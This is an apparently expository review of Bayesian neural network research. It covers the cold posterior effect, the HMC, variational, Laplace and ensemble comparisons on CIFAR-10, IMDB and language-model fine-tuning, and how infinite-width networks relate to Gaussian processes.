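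At $T = 1$, HMC had better accuracy and NLL than SGD and the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, on IMDB and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 89.64%, apparently an average over single chains, so the three chains together may have done slightly better. SGD reached 83.44%, which puts the accuracy cost at −6.2 points. The deep ensemble reached 88.49%. HMC and SGD predicted the same class on only 85% of the test images, so averaging over a deep network's posterior can change a great many labels, unlike in the random features model. (Some of those differences would also appear between two SGD runs.)

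Individual HMC samples were often confidently wrong. On some test images, the probability of the true class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across samples. The samples' averaged predictions were more cautious and slightly underconfident overall, while the SGD network was very overconfident.

Izmailov and colleagues also ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation:

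| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | NLL, $T = 1$ | NLL, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

With every normalisation used, cooling improved accuracy when the data were augmented and reduced it when they were not. Ordinary image networks depend on augmentation, but with batch normalisation it added only half a point under the Bayes posterior ($T = 1$), compared with about 6 points at $T = 0.1$.

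The last row doesn't fit well with the earlier experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, who reported 87.1% at $T = 1$ for nominally the same configuration, and a small gain from cooling instead of a loss. Some setting must have differed. Both experiments still agree on the main question, since the clear benefit of cold posteriors disappeared in each when augmentation was removed.

Augmentation can't explain the original IMDB result, because neither group augmented the reviews. HMC had its best accuracy and NLL on IMDB at $T = 1$, out of temperatures from 0.03 to 10. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$, well above the original paper's figure of about 81%. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the sampler. The prior may matter too, since its variance was tuned to 1/40 for HMC but was 1 in the original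 paper.

### Winning the matched contest

The HMC result answers the question of what averaging does when all else is nearly equal. It does not make HMC the most accurate classifier in this dispute, as the accuracies on CIFAR-10 show:

| Classifier | Augmentation | $T$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (Wenzel and colleagues) | Yes | – | 92.22% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling (Wenzel and colleagues) | Yes | 1 | 88.2% |
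| HMC (Izmailov and colleagues) | No | 1 | 89.64% |
| Deep ensemble (Izmailov and colleagues) | No | – | 88.49% |
| SGD (Izmailov and colleagues) | No | – | 83.44% |

A single SGD network trained with augmentation beats HMC by 2.6 points and uses a tiny fraction of the computation. The two SGD networks differ by 8.8 points, which is more than either differs from any Bayesian classifier in the table. Augmentation is probably the main reason, although the better network also had batch normalisation and about 9,000 more training images. A paper could therefore report that Bayesian averaging gains about 6 points or loses about 3 on the same dataset, depending on which SGD network it uses as the baseline.

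A practitioner who wants the highest accuracy would keep the data augmentation and, if they want to average over posterior samples, cool the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues beat their SGD network this way, but their cold ensemble contained 27 networks. A deep ensemble of similar size, trained with the same augmentation, would be a fairer comparison.

### Whether the chains converged

Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can prove that a chain has converged to the posterior. Most of the posterior mass could in principle lie in regions that none of the chains reached.

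Their main diagnostic, $\hat R$, compares the spread of all the chains pooled with the average spread within each one. A value near 1 means that the chains are exploring the same region. For the predicted probabilities, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. For the weights it was mostly small but sometimes very large, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space. This is a limited concern because many different weight settings compute the same function.

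The agreement between chains is less reassuring. One chain chose the same class as the other two combined on 94% of CIFAR-10 test images. Fully converged chains would also disagree sometimes, since 240 correlated samples are not many, but a 6% disagreement is large compared with an accuracy difference of one or two points. The 1.2-point lead over the deep ensemble is therefore less secure than the 6-point lead over SGD. Four stochastic-gradient samplers that need less compute than HMC, also at $T = 1$ and without augmentation, scored between 87.5% and 89.6%, so the lead over SGD doesn't depend on HMC alone.

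The diagnostics in the earlier study leave a larger gap because they test each step of the simulation but not whether the samples cover the posterior. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) used the same sampler and checks, and conceded that the sampling might be inaccurate even when every check passes.

### How augmentation distorts the likelihood

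When practitioners train with augmentation, they replace each image $x_i$ with a randomly altered copy $x'$ every time it comes up. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, show that a sampler run on such data targets the average log probability over the copies,

$$\mathcal{L}_i(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\log p(y_i \mid x', w)\bigr].$$

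This is not the logarithm of a valid likelihood, because a likelihood must add up to the same total over the possible labels for every image. Suppose there are two classes and two copies of an image, and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on the other. The formula then assigns each class $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, for a total of 0.6. If the network had given the same probabilities on both copies, the total would have been 1.

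The copies share one human label, so they are not independent and shouldn't be counted as separate data points. Their number also has no natural limit, and if each one counted as a data point, the prior would cease to matter with infinitely many copies. Nabarro and colleagues averaged the network's outputs over the copies before taking the logarithm, which gives a valid likelihood. With a small fixed set of copies, they could compute it exactly. The cold posterior effect persisted, so the invalid likelihood can't be its only cause.

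Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, offer a better explanation, which concerns how much a single label counts. Imagine a network that can set the probabilities for each training image freely, with every combination equally likely beforehand. After it sees one label, the posterior mean probability of the labelled class among $C$ classes is

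$$\frac{2}{C + 1}.$$

That is 18% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for CIFAR-100. A real network uses the same weights for all images, so its confidence may be much higher, but under the standard likelihood by itself, labels are weak evidence.

Augmentation weakens the evidence further. Averaging the logarithm over $K$ copies of an image gives each copy only a $1/K$ share of the label, so the mean for each copy becomes $(1 + 1/K)/(C + 1/K)$. For ten classes and ten copies this is 10.9%, barely above the 10% of a blind guess. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ multiplies the evidence by ten and brings the mean back to 18%. This would explain why the posterior at $T = 1$ gained so little from augmentation, and why cooling made such a difference.

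The labels in CIFAR-10 are also nearly all correct, so a likelihood that allows for a lot of label noise misdescribes them. Kapoor and colleagues built a likelihood with an explicit setting for label noise. At $T = 1$, it matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors, even with augmentation. On this account, the accuracy cost in the original study came from a mistaken assumption about the labels, not from averaging. Researchers still have to choose the noise setting, much as they would choose a temperature, but its meaning is clearer.

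*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) derives conditions under which augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect, roughly when the altered images carry extra information about how the data were generated.

### Curated labels

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) builds its argument on how people assemble benchmarks. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently, and an image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If one person would choose class $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, all of them choose it with probability $p(y \mid x, w)^S$. Counting the agreed label once therefore understates the evidence by a factor of $S$, and a temperature of about $1/S$ corrects for this. The correction is only approximate, partly because the rejected images also carry information and the classifier is not trained on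 them.

Aitchison tested the idea on two datasets drawn from Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each. One contained random galaxies, and the other contained those on which the volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones. In another experiment, training on about 50 human labels per CIFAR-10 image instead of the one official label nearly eliminated the effect. Aitchison admits this is unsurprising, since 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as cooling does, but argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. Adding random errors to the labels also weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

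Some of the benefit of cooling may not come from averaging. Aitchison found a very strong effect in single networks trained to the MAP estimate, after removing batch normalisation. The temperature applied only to the likelihood, because cooling the whole posterior does not move its peak. Lowering the likelihood temperature is equivalent to weakening the weight penalty, so the improvement suggests that the prior was too strong for the point-estimate classifier as well.

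Noci and colleagues tested more rigorously whether curation causes the cold posterior effect. People curated both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, yet without augmentation $T = 1$ was close to optimal on both. They then simulated curation, with neural networks in place of the human labellers. The effect appeared only when they curated the test images as well as the training images. Curation can evidently produce the effect, but it probably isn't the cause on CIFAR-10.

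### What a better prior changes

Noci and colleagues found stronger evidence against the prior by shrinking the dataset, which gives the prior more influence. They saw no cold posterior effect on the full SVHN training set without augmentation, but it appeared on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images and was stronger on the smaller ones. The curation theory instead predicts the same best temperature at every dataset size. However, they measured NLL, so the result is weaker evidence of how many classification errors the prior causes.

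In a toy problem with two overlapping clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line, the posterior at $T = 1$ produced a more complicated boundary than the cold posterior did. Noci and colleagues suspect that standard Gaussian priors give too much weight to complicated functions, but they did not show this for real data.

Fortuin and colleagues tried priors that better match the weights of trained networks. According to Noci and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, improved fully connected networks and reduced the cold posterior effect. The gains were smaller in convolutional networks. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights in an image filter improved a ResNet's performance on CIFAR-10, but Nabarro and colleagues note that these priors also increased the cold posterior effect. A better prior can thus raise performance at $T = 1$ and even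 more at lower temperatures. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one effect that Fortuin and colleagues reported on clothing images without augmentation was only about 0.25 points of accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference in their tests. On IMDB, a Gaussian prior gave 86.6%, a mixture of two Gaussians 86.3% and a heavier-tailed logistic prior 86.9%. Results were better than SGD's at every prior variance they tried, although very small variances reduced performance. The choice among simple priors also mattered little for the approximations Cheng and colleagues compared, which need less computation. The prior seems to matter mainly when data are scarce relative to the size of the network.

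A cold posterior can improve predictions even when the posterior has an exact formula and needs no sampling. Noci and colleagues cite work by Adlam, Snoek and Smith that found this in Gaussian-process regression when the model assumed too much noise in the data. Together with the HMC results, this makes it unlikely that the cold posterior effect has a single cause. Data augmentation is the best-supported cause of the 4-point loss on CIFAR-10.

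### Images unlike the training set

People often recommend Bayesian networks for inputs that differ from the training data, where the sampled models should disagree most. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-10, using low confidence to flag images from other datasets. They scored each method by the probability that a random image from another dataset gets lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance. HMC scored 0.881 on SVHN, compared with 0.853 for the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images, HMC was only slightly better, at 0.857 compared with 0.853. A specialised detection method did better than either, scoring 0.991 on SVHN and 0.882 on CIFAR-100.

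HMC lost its 6-point advantage over SGD when the images were corrupted. Izmailov and colleagues used versions of the CIFAR-10 test set with 16 kinds of damage, such as added noise, at five intensities. Averaged over all of them, HMC's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 70.9%, while SGD's fell from 83.4% to 71.0%. On the most heavily corrupted images, SGD was more accurate. The deep ensemble averaged 77.0%, and a simple stochastic-gradient sampler averaged 78.8%. Since that sampler approximates the posterior less accurately than HMC does, Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the robustness previously credited to Bayesian methods may come from poor approximation of the posterior.

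They reproduced the problem with a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With strong noise added to the test images, an SGD network was still nearly 60% accurate, while individual HMC samples were around 20% accurate. HMC samples fit the training data less closely than an SGD solution does. Averaging the samples more than compensates for this on clean images, but on noisy images they are too inaccurate for averaging to compensate. Most weights in the larger networks also had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior, which means the training data had barely constrained them. Such weights may begin to affect predictions when the inputs are unfamiliar, though this is a conjecture.

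Sampling at $T = 0.001$ closed the gap to SGD on the noisy digits. No augmentation was used, so it cannot explain the gap. The best temperature therefore depends on the test images as well as the training images. Changing the width of the Gaussian prior did not help. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Izmailov and others later traced the failure to standard priors and reduced it with a prior that accounts for the training inputs.

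## Experiments with affordable approximations

Almost no one has the hardware to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 processors, so in practice a Bayesian neural network usually means one that uses variational inference, a Laplace approximation or an ensemble. The accuracy of these methods can differ by several percentage points on the same data. Variational methods that treat every weight as independent lose the most accuracy, at least with light tuning. Ensembles usually gain accuracy, but they require several times the computation, and a single larger network might gain as much from the same computation.

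### Seven methods on three image collections

In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a comparison of seven low-compute methods with an SGD network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). They tried up to four priors per method, from the light-tailed Gaussian to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy, and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, with three random seeds for each combination.

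Three of the methods place a Gaussian around one solution. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a variance for every weight by gradient descent. Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) fits the same kind of Gaussian, but estimates the curvature of the loss during training and uses that estimate to set the step sizes and the variances. The third method, a Laplace approximation, treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights near the MAP estimate.

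The other four are particle methods, which train several networks together. Each network moves toward high posterior density, while a repulsive force keeps them from all settling on the same solution. The force acts on the weights in two of the methods and on the predictions in the other two.

Bayes by Backprop and IVON were the least accurate on all three collections, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation was slightly more accurate and did well on NLL but poorly on ECE. The particle methods often matched or beat SGD. Within each method, the accuracy curves for the different priors nearly overlapped. Lowering the temperature helped the three Gaussian methods a lot and the particle methods much less.

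The particle methods had an advantage over the SGD baseline because they averaged several networks and it used only one. The comparison did not include a plain deep ensemble, so it is unclear how much the repulsion contributed. The finding about priors is also narrow, because Cheng and colleagues varied the shape of the prior but kept its other settings fixed.

### Why independent weights can make predictions too uncertain

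Mean-field variational inference treats a model's weights as independent and understates their spread. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that it nevertheless often overstates the spread of the predictions on inputs that resemble the training data. Textbooks warn of the opposite problem, that the method makes a model overconfident.

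Their simplest example is a linear model with two weights, which predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In every training example the two inputs are equal, so the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. To put illustrative numbers on this, give each weight a prior variance of 1 and suppose that the exact posterior has the inverse covariance matrix

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 12 \\ 12 & 13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

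The best factorised Gaussian has the same mean as the exact posterior. It gives each weight a variance of one over the corresponding diagonal entry, here $1/13 = 0.077$. The variances of the predictions are then:

| Input | Exact posterior | Factorised Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.71, 0.71)$, like the training data | 0.04 | 0.077 |
| $(0.71, -0.71)$, unlike the training data | 1.00 | 0.077 |

On inputs like the training data, the factorised approximation's predictions have nearly twice the correct variance, even though its weight variances make it look far too confident, adding up to 0.15 over the two weights compared with 1.04 for the exact posterior. Cooling multiplies the variance by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged, so $T = 0.52$ would make these predictions exactly right. Inputs of the second kind would need $T = 13$, so no single temperature suits both.

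The problem grows with the number of weights. With 1,024 weights and the same amount of information about the one direction that the data cover, the exact variance in that direction is still 0.04, but the factorised Gaussian gives 0.98. The prior variance was 1, so the approximation has lost nearly all the information in the data. Odgers and colleagues simulated this case and found that the mean-field predictions were almost indistinguishable from the prior's and had a far worse NLL than the MAP estimate. They also proved that in Bayesian linear regression with this kind of prior, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact value.

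Neural networks resemble the 1,024-weight case, since their loss is nearly flat in most directions and steep in a few. When Odgers and colleagues fitted two small IVON networks to points on a sine curve, the predictions were much less certain with 512 units per layer than with 16, although both means fitted reasonably well. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) found that mean-field networks with 1,000 or more sigmoid units reverted completely to the prior in a regression problem, regardless of the data. This did not happen with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same networks, or in networks with the more common ReLU units.

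So the approximation alone can cause a cold posterior effect, even when the prior and likelihood are correct and the data is not augmented. This fits the seven-method comparison, where cooling helped the Gaussian approximations most.

It does not directly explain a loss of accuracy. In the linear model only the variance is wrong, and in a two-class model with a Gaussian latent value, extra variance cannot change the predicted label. In a deep network, accuracy is probably lost during training. Variational training looks for means that still work when random noise is added to every weight, and with too much noise, no setting of the means fits the data well.

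### Variational training that keeps its accuracy

The inventors of IVON have reported much better results with it. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet and got 77.46% accuracy, compared with 76.63% for SGD. NLL fell from 0.917 to 0.869 and ECE from 0.038 to 0.022. They also trained GPT-2 language models from scratch. For the largest, with 773 million parameters, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models. (Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per word fragment.)

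They compared more methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20 and averaging over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 91.52% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.45% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.57% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
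| Five IVON models | 94.37% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at test time and averages the results. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits late in training. Only Bayes by Backprop clearly lowers accuracy, by 0.8 points. The Laplace approximation's drop of 0.3 points is within the variation between runs.

Averaging 64 sampled networks contributed only 0.16 points of IVON's 0.8-point accuracy gain over a point estimate on ImageNet. A single network with the weights set to their posterior means was already 77.30% accurate. That network is another point estimate, and it keeps most of the gain but doesn't require running 64 networks for every prediction. Training with noise on the weights seems to find better solutions, perhaps because it favours regions where the loss is flat, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

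IVON's accuracy does depend on how much noise it starts with. Shen and colleagues varied the initial curvature estimate on CIFAR-10, which sets the initial spread of every weight. Converted into approximate standard deviations, some of their results were:

| Initial standard deviation | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 9.9% | 2.303 |
| 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 |
| 0.020 | 91.7% | 0.278 |
| 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 |
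| 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 |

At the top of the table, the network does no better than random guessing among ten classes. The initial value also has a lasting effect, because IVON updates its curvature estimate very slowly. With the settings of the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the initial value still has a weight of about 14% after 200 epochs. The experimenter therefore partly chooses the width of the posterior, much as one chooses a temperature.

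This goes some way toward explaining why IVON beat SGD in one paper and came near the bottom in the other. Cheng and colleagues searched over learning rates, schedules and batch sizes but not over the initial curvature. Other differences also favoured IVON in its inventors' hands:

- Shen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, with a short warm-up and a smooth decay to zero. Cheng and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.01, either constant or halved at intervals.
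- Shen and colleagues found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation and replaced it in their ImageNet network. The standard ResNet-18 includes it, so IVON was at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10 if Cheng and colleagues kept the standard design.
- Cheng and colleagues used no data augmentation. Shen and colleagues probably did, since their SGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above the 83% that Izmailov and colleagues got from a similar network without it.

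IVON was still weaker than the particle methods at a temperature of $10^{-7}$, where almost no noise remains, so too much noise can't be the whole explanation. Some of its deficit must come from the optimisation recipe or the fixed prior. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, but both results are believable. Mean-field training can match SGD with a good recipe and loses accuracy with a hastily chosen one.

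The choice of baseline can matter as much as the training method. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DeBERTaV3 on eight standard tasks, IVON's average score was 91.1, above the 90.7 from their own AdamW runs but below the 91.4 average that DeBERTaV3's creators had published for AdamW. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores.

### Restricting what is uncertain

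Another way to limit the loss of accuracy is to treat fewer parts of the network as uncertain. A last-layer Laplace approximation keeps all the earlier layers fixed. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the hidden layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in the network's internal representation. Both methods need only one pass through the earlier layers, where most of the computation happens.

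A different restriction is to write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and put independent Gaussians on their entries. Weights that share an entry then vary together, so the posterior is no longer fully factorised. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this on film-review sentences, with small transformers trained from scratch:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Parameters | Training time |
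|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.2% | 0.490 | 9.9 million | – |
| Mean-field, full matrices | 75.2% | 0.552 | 19.8 million | 23.1 min |
| Mean-field, thin matrices | 80.6% | 0.527 | 1.5 million | 8.2 min |
| Deep ensemble of five | 82.5% | 0.434 | 49.6 million | 64.7 min |

The loss of accuracy falls from 6.0 points to 0.6. Part of the improvement may come from having 13 times fewer noisy parameters. The ordinary network had a lower NLL than both variational networks, so neither made up for its lost accuracy with better probabilities. Toure and Stephens could, however, use the variational networks to flag news articles as unlike the film reviews, by measuring how much the sampled networks' predictions differed. The ordinary network scored exactly at chance on this test because a single network has no such differences to measure. A fairer test would also have used the ordinary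 network's confidence.

### Ensembles or one larger network

The deep ensembles in these experiments beat a single member by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on the film reviews. They also had five times the parameters and took roughly five times the computation to train. Someone with that much computation could train one larger network instead.

Shen and colleagues also trained bigger single networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, which can be roughly compared with an ensemble. An ensemble of five ResNet-20s, with about 1.4 million parameters in total, was 93.6% accurate. A single network of another design with about 1 million parameters reached 92.5%, one with 4 million reached 93.7%, and one with 11 million reached 94.0%. The ensemble did well for its size, but these networks differ in architecture as well as size.

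Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether ensembles offer anything that a larger network cannot. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single wider network that had nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 (0.084). The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images (the correlation between their improvements was 0.81). On a newly collected version of the test set, the correlation was 0.76 and the Brier scores were again nearly the same (0.210).

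Abe and colleagues then looked at robustness, using 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. A single network's accuracy on its original test set closely predicted its accuracy on shifted images. Ensembles followed the same relationship, so they were more accurate on shifted images only to the extent that they were more accurate on the original test set. The same held for NLL and the Brier score. This weakens the argument that ensembles offer special protection against unfamiliar data. But the comparison matched models by performance, not computation, and they note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

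Two theoretical papers from 2024 found no accuracy advantage for ensembles over a single model with the same total number of parameters. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, proved for random features models that splitting a fixed number of parameters among more members raises the expected test error, if the weight penalty is optimal in every case. The increase is small when each member has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that deep ensembles perform about as well as larger single networks with the same total number of parameters.

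Recent work on language models favours ensembles, mainly when data are scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the amount of text and estimated the loss that each strategy would approach with unlimited computation. The estimates were 3.43 for one ever-larger model and 3.34 for an ever-larger ensemble of 300-million-parameter models. An ensemble of just three such models had a lower loss than the single model's limit. The single models had carefully tuned penalties, so poor regularisation is not an obvious explanation for the gap. The paper suggests that the gap may arise because a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separately trained networks learn different ones. A random features model could not show this advantage because its features are fixed from the start, which may be why the theorem gives the opposite result.

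*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) gives a rule for when to begin. With $U$ word fragments of training text, a second model becomes worthwhile once the computing budget exceeds about

$$C_2 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{4} \times U^{1.9}.$$

For 100 million fragments, a second model becomes worthwhile at about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and a third at roughly 3.4 times as many. Below the first threshold, the whole compute budget should go to one model.

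Two theoretical papers from November 2026 show how much the benefit of ensembling depends on the alternatives allowed. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares ensembles of different sizes with equal total parameters or equal training computation. If the known scaling laws continue to hold, the larger ensemble always has the lower loss beyond some scale. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* compares widening a single model with adding ensemble members, using a simplified model of repeated training on the same data. When the budget was large, a single model allowed to grow to 16 times the original width limit beat ensembles of up to 32 models at the original limit.

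All the language-model results are for loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. Many comparisons also put the ensemble at a disadvantage by training its members with the settings that work best for a single model. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls the resulting mismatch the ensemble optimality gap. In the experiments with fixed text, the members of a large ensemble worked best when trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model, presumably because averaging cancels some of their overfitting.

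For image classifiers, then, there is good evidence that ensembles beat their own members, but little that they beat an equally expensive single network.

### Fine-tuning language models

Most people who need a text classifier now adapt a pretrained language model instead of training a network from scratch. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

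$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with, for example, eight columns and eight rows. Since only these corrections are trainable, a posterior over them is affordable even when the full model has billions of weights. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a finished correction. BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, learns a mean and a variance for each entry of $A$ during training.

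Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, compared these with their own IVON version on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters. They used six sets of common-sense and science questions and five runs per method. The table gives averages over the six sets:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy cost | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (point estimate) | 79.5% | – | 0.187 | 1.74 |
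| Laplace, some correlations kept | 79.2% | 0.3 | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| Laplace, independent weights | 76.4% | 3.1 | 0.199 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 1.1 | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1% | −0.6 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7% | −1.2 | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| IVON, mean only | 80.8% | −1.3 | 0.133 | 0.80 |

The two Laplace rows differ only in the Gaussian placed around the AdamW solution. Treating the weights as independent lowered accuracy by almost three points more than the other version did. Nearly all of this extra loss came from two sets of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 61.8% and from 88.4% to 80.5%. On the three sets with only two possible answers, both versions stayed within 0.3 points of AdamW, as we would expect from the two-class formula for Laplace approximations.

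Averaging over samples halved BLoB's ECE but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points compared with using the mean alone. On one dataset, BLoB was 4.6 points less accurate than AdamW. Sampling barely reduced IVON's accuracy, but it also improved IVON's probabilities less. IVON's lead over AdamW is not purely Bayesian, because Cong and colleagues also deleted the 10% of correction weights with the highest posterior variance, which they report improves calibration and sometimes accuracy.

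*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports a large gain in accuracy where Cong and colleagues found a loss. On one test set of questions like those in the training set, the MAP baseline was 77.7% accurate, BLoB with 10 samples 81.5%, and the paper's own method 81.6%. Most of this gain disappeared on other kinds of questions, where the average accuracies over six test sets were 52.4%, 52.6% and 53.5%, respectively. The Bayesian methods were still much better calibrated on these questions.

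Accuracy results on other kinds of input are closer. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports 89.0% for IVON and 88.6% for AdamW on one task, and 67.2% and 67.4% on another, with lower ECE for IVON on both. These figures use only IVON's mean, so they reflect the change in training method, not the effect of averaging. The extra computation for training can be small. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports an increase of 0.8% to 4.2% over AdamW.

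Some standard tests can hardly reveal a loss of accuracy. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that a strong pretrained model already answers most of the questions correctly. On one science set, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the choice of fine-tuning method could make little difference. When they compared ordinary fine-tuning with BLoB and a newer method on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the accuracies were nearly the same at every model size they tested. This is weak evidence that Bayesian averaging doesn't reduce accuracy, because the answers depended mostly on the frozen weights.

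The methods differed more clearly on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice sentence puzzles where fine-tuning on a small training set raised accuracy from 51% to 76%. With few training examples, the Bayesian methods had better NLL and ECE than the point estimates. As the training set grew, all the methods converged to similar scores on every measure, including accuracy. The sampling methods made ten passes through the whole model for each prediction and were much slower than ordinary fine-tuning. Laplace-LoRA avoided the repeated passes, but it was still slower than a point estimate, and its memory use grew so fast with model size that the larger models were hard to run.

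## Gaussian processes against convolutional networks and kernel machines

GP classifiers have trailed convolutional networks by tens of percentage points in accuracy on photographs. *Deep convolutional Gaussian processes* (Blomqvist, Kaski and Heinonen, 2018) gives 64.6% as the best earlier GP result on CIFAR-10 and 94.81% for DenseNet, a large convolutional network. Bayesian averaging probably explains very little of that gap. A Bayesian neural network can have the same architecture as a point-estimate network, but a GP has a kernel instead, and most kernels compare photographs poorly. Infinitely wide networks can help separate the effect of the kernel from that of Bayesian averaging, because they are GPs whose kernels come from ordinary network architectures.

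### Networks of infinite width

A network with random weights is a random function. Suppose its last hidden layer has $n$ units with activations $h_i(x)$, and the output weights are independent Gaussians. Given the hidden layer, the outputs for any set of images are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance proportional to

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i(x)\,h_i(x').$$

As $n$ grows, this average converges to a value that doesn't depend on the network's particular random weights. In the limit, the network is a GP with kernel $K$, and the same argument works layer by layer for deep networks. A Bayesian can therefore compute the predictions of an infinitely wide network without building one. But the architecture fixes the kernel before any labels are used, so the hidden layers can't adapt to the data.

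Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, compared such GPs with finite networks trained by SGD. These are their test errors on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | GP | Network that fits every training label | Network without that restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06% | 45.52% | 44.73% |
| Convolutional, small learning rate | 32.86% | 33.31% | 22.89% |
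| Convolutional, large learning rate | 32.86% | 24.76% | 17.64% |
| Convolutional with pooling | 22.57% | 14.85% | 15.65% |

The learning rate applies only to the networks, so the GP is the same in the second and third rows. Compared with networks that fit every training label, the GP leads by 4.5 points in the fully connected case and roughly ties with a convolutional network trained at a small learning rate. The convolutional network leads by 8 points when trained at a large learning rate, and by almost 8 points when both models use pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image.

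The tie depends on a rule that practitioners wouldn't impose. Novak and colleagues required networks to fit the training labels perfectly, because the correspondence with their GPs breaks down otherwise. Without the rule, the network with the small learning rate beats the GP by 10 points. The pooling row is also uneven, because it compares the best of many networks with a single GP. Novak and colleagues evaluated only one pooled GP because its kernel required so much computation.

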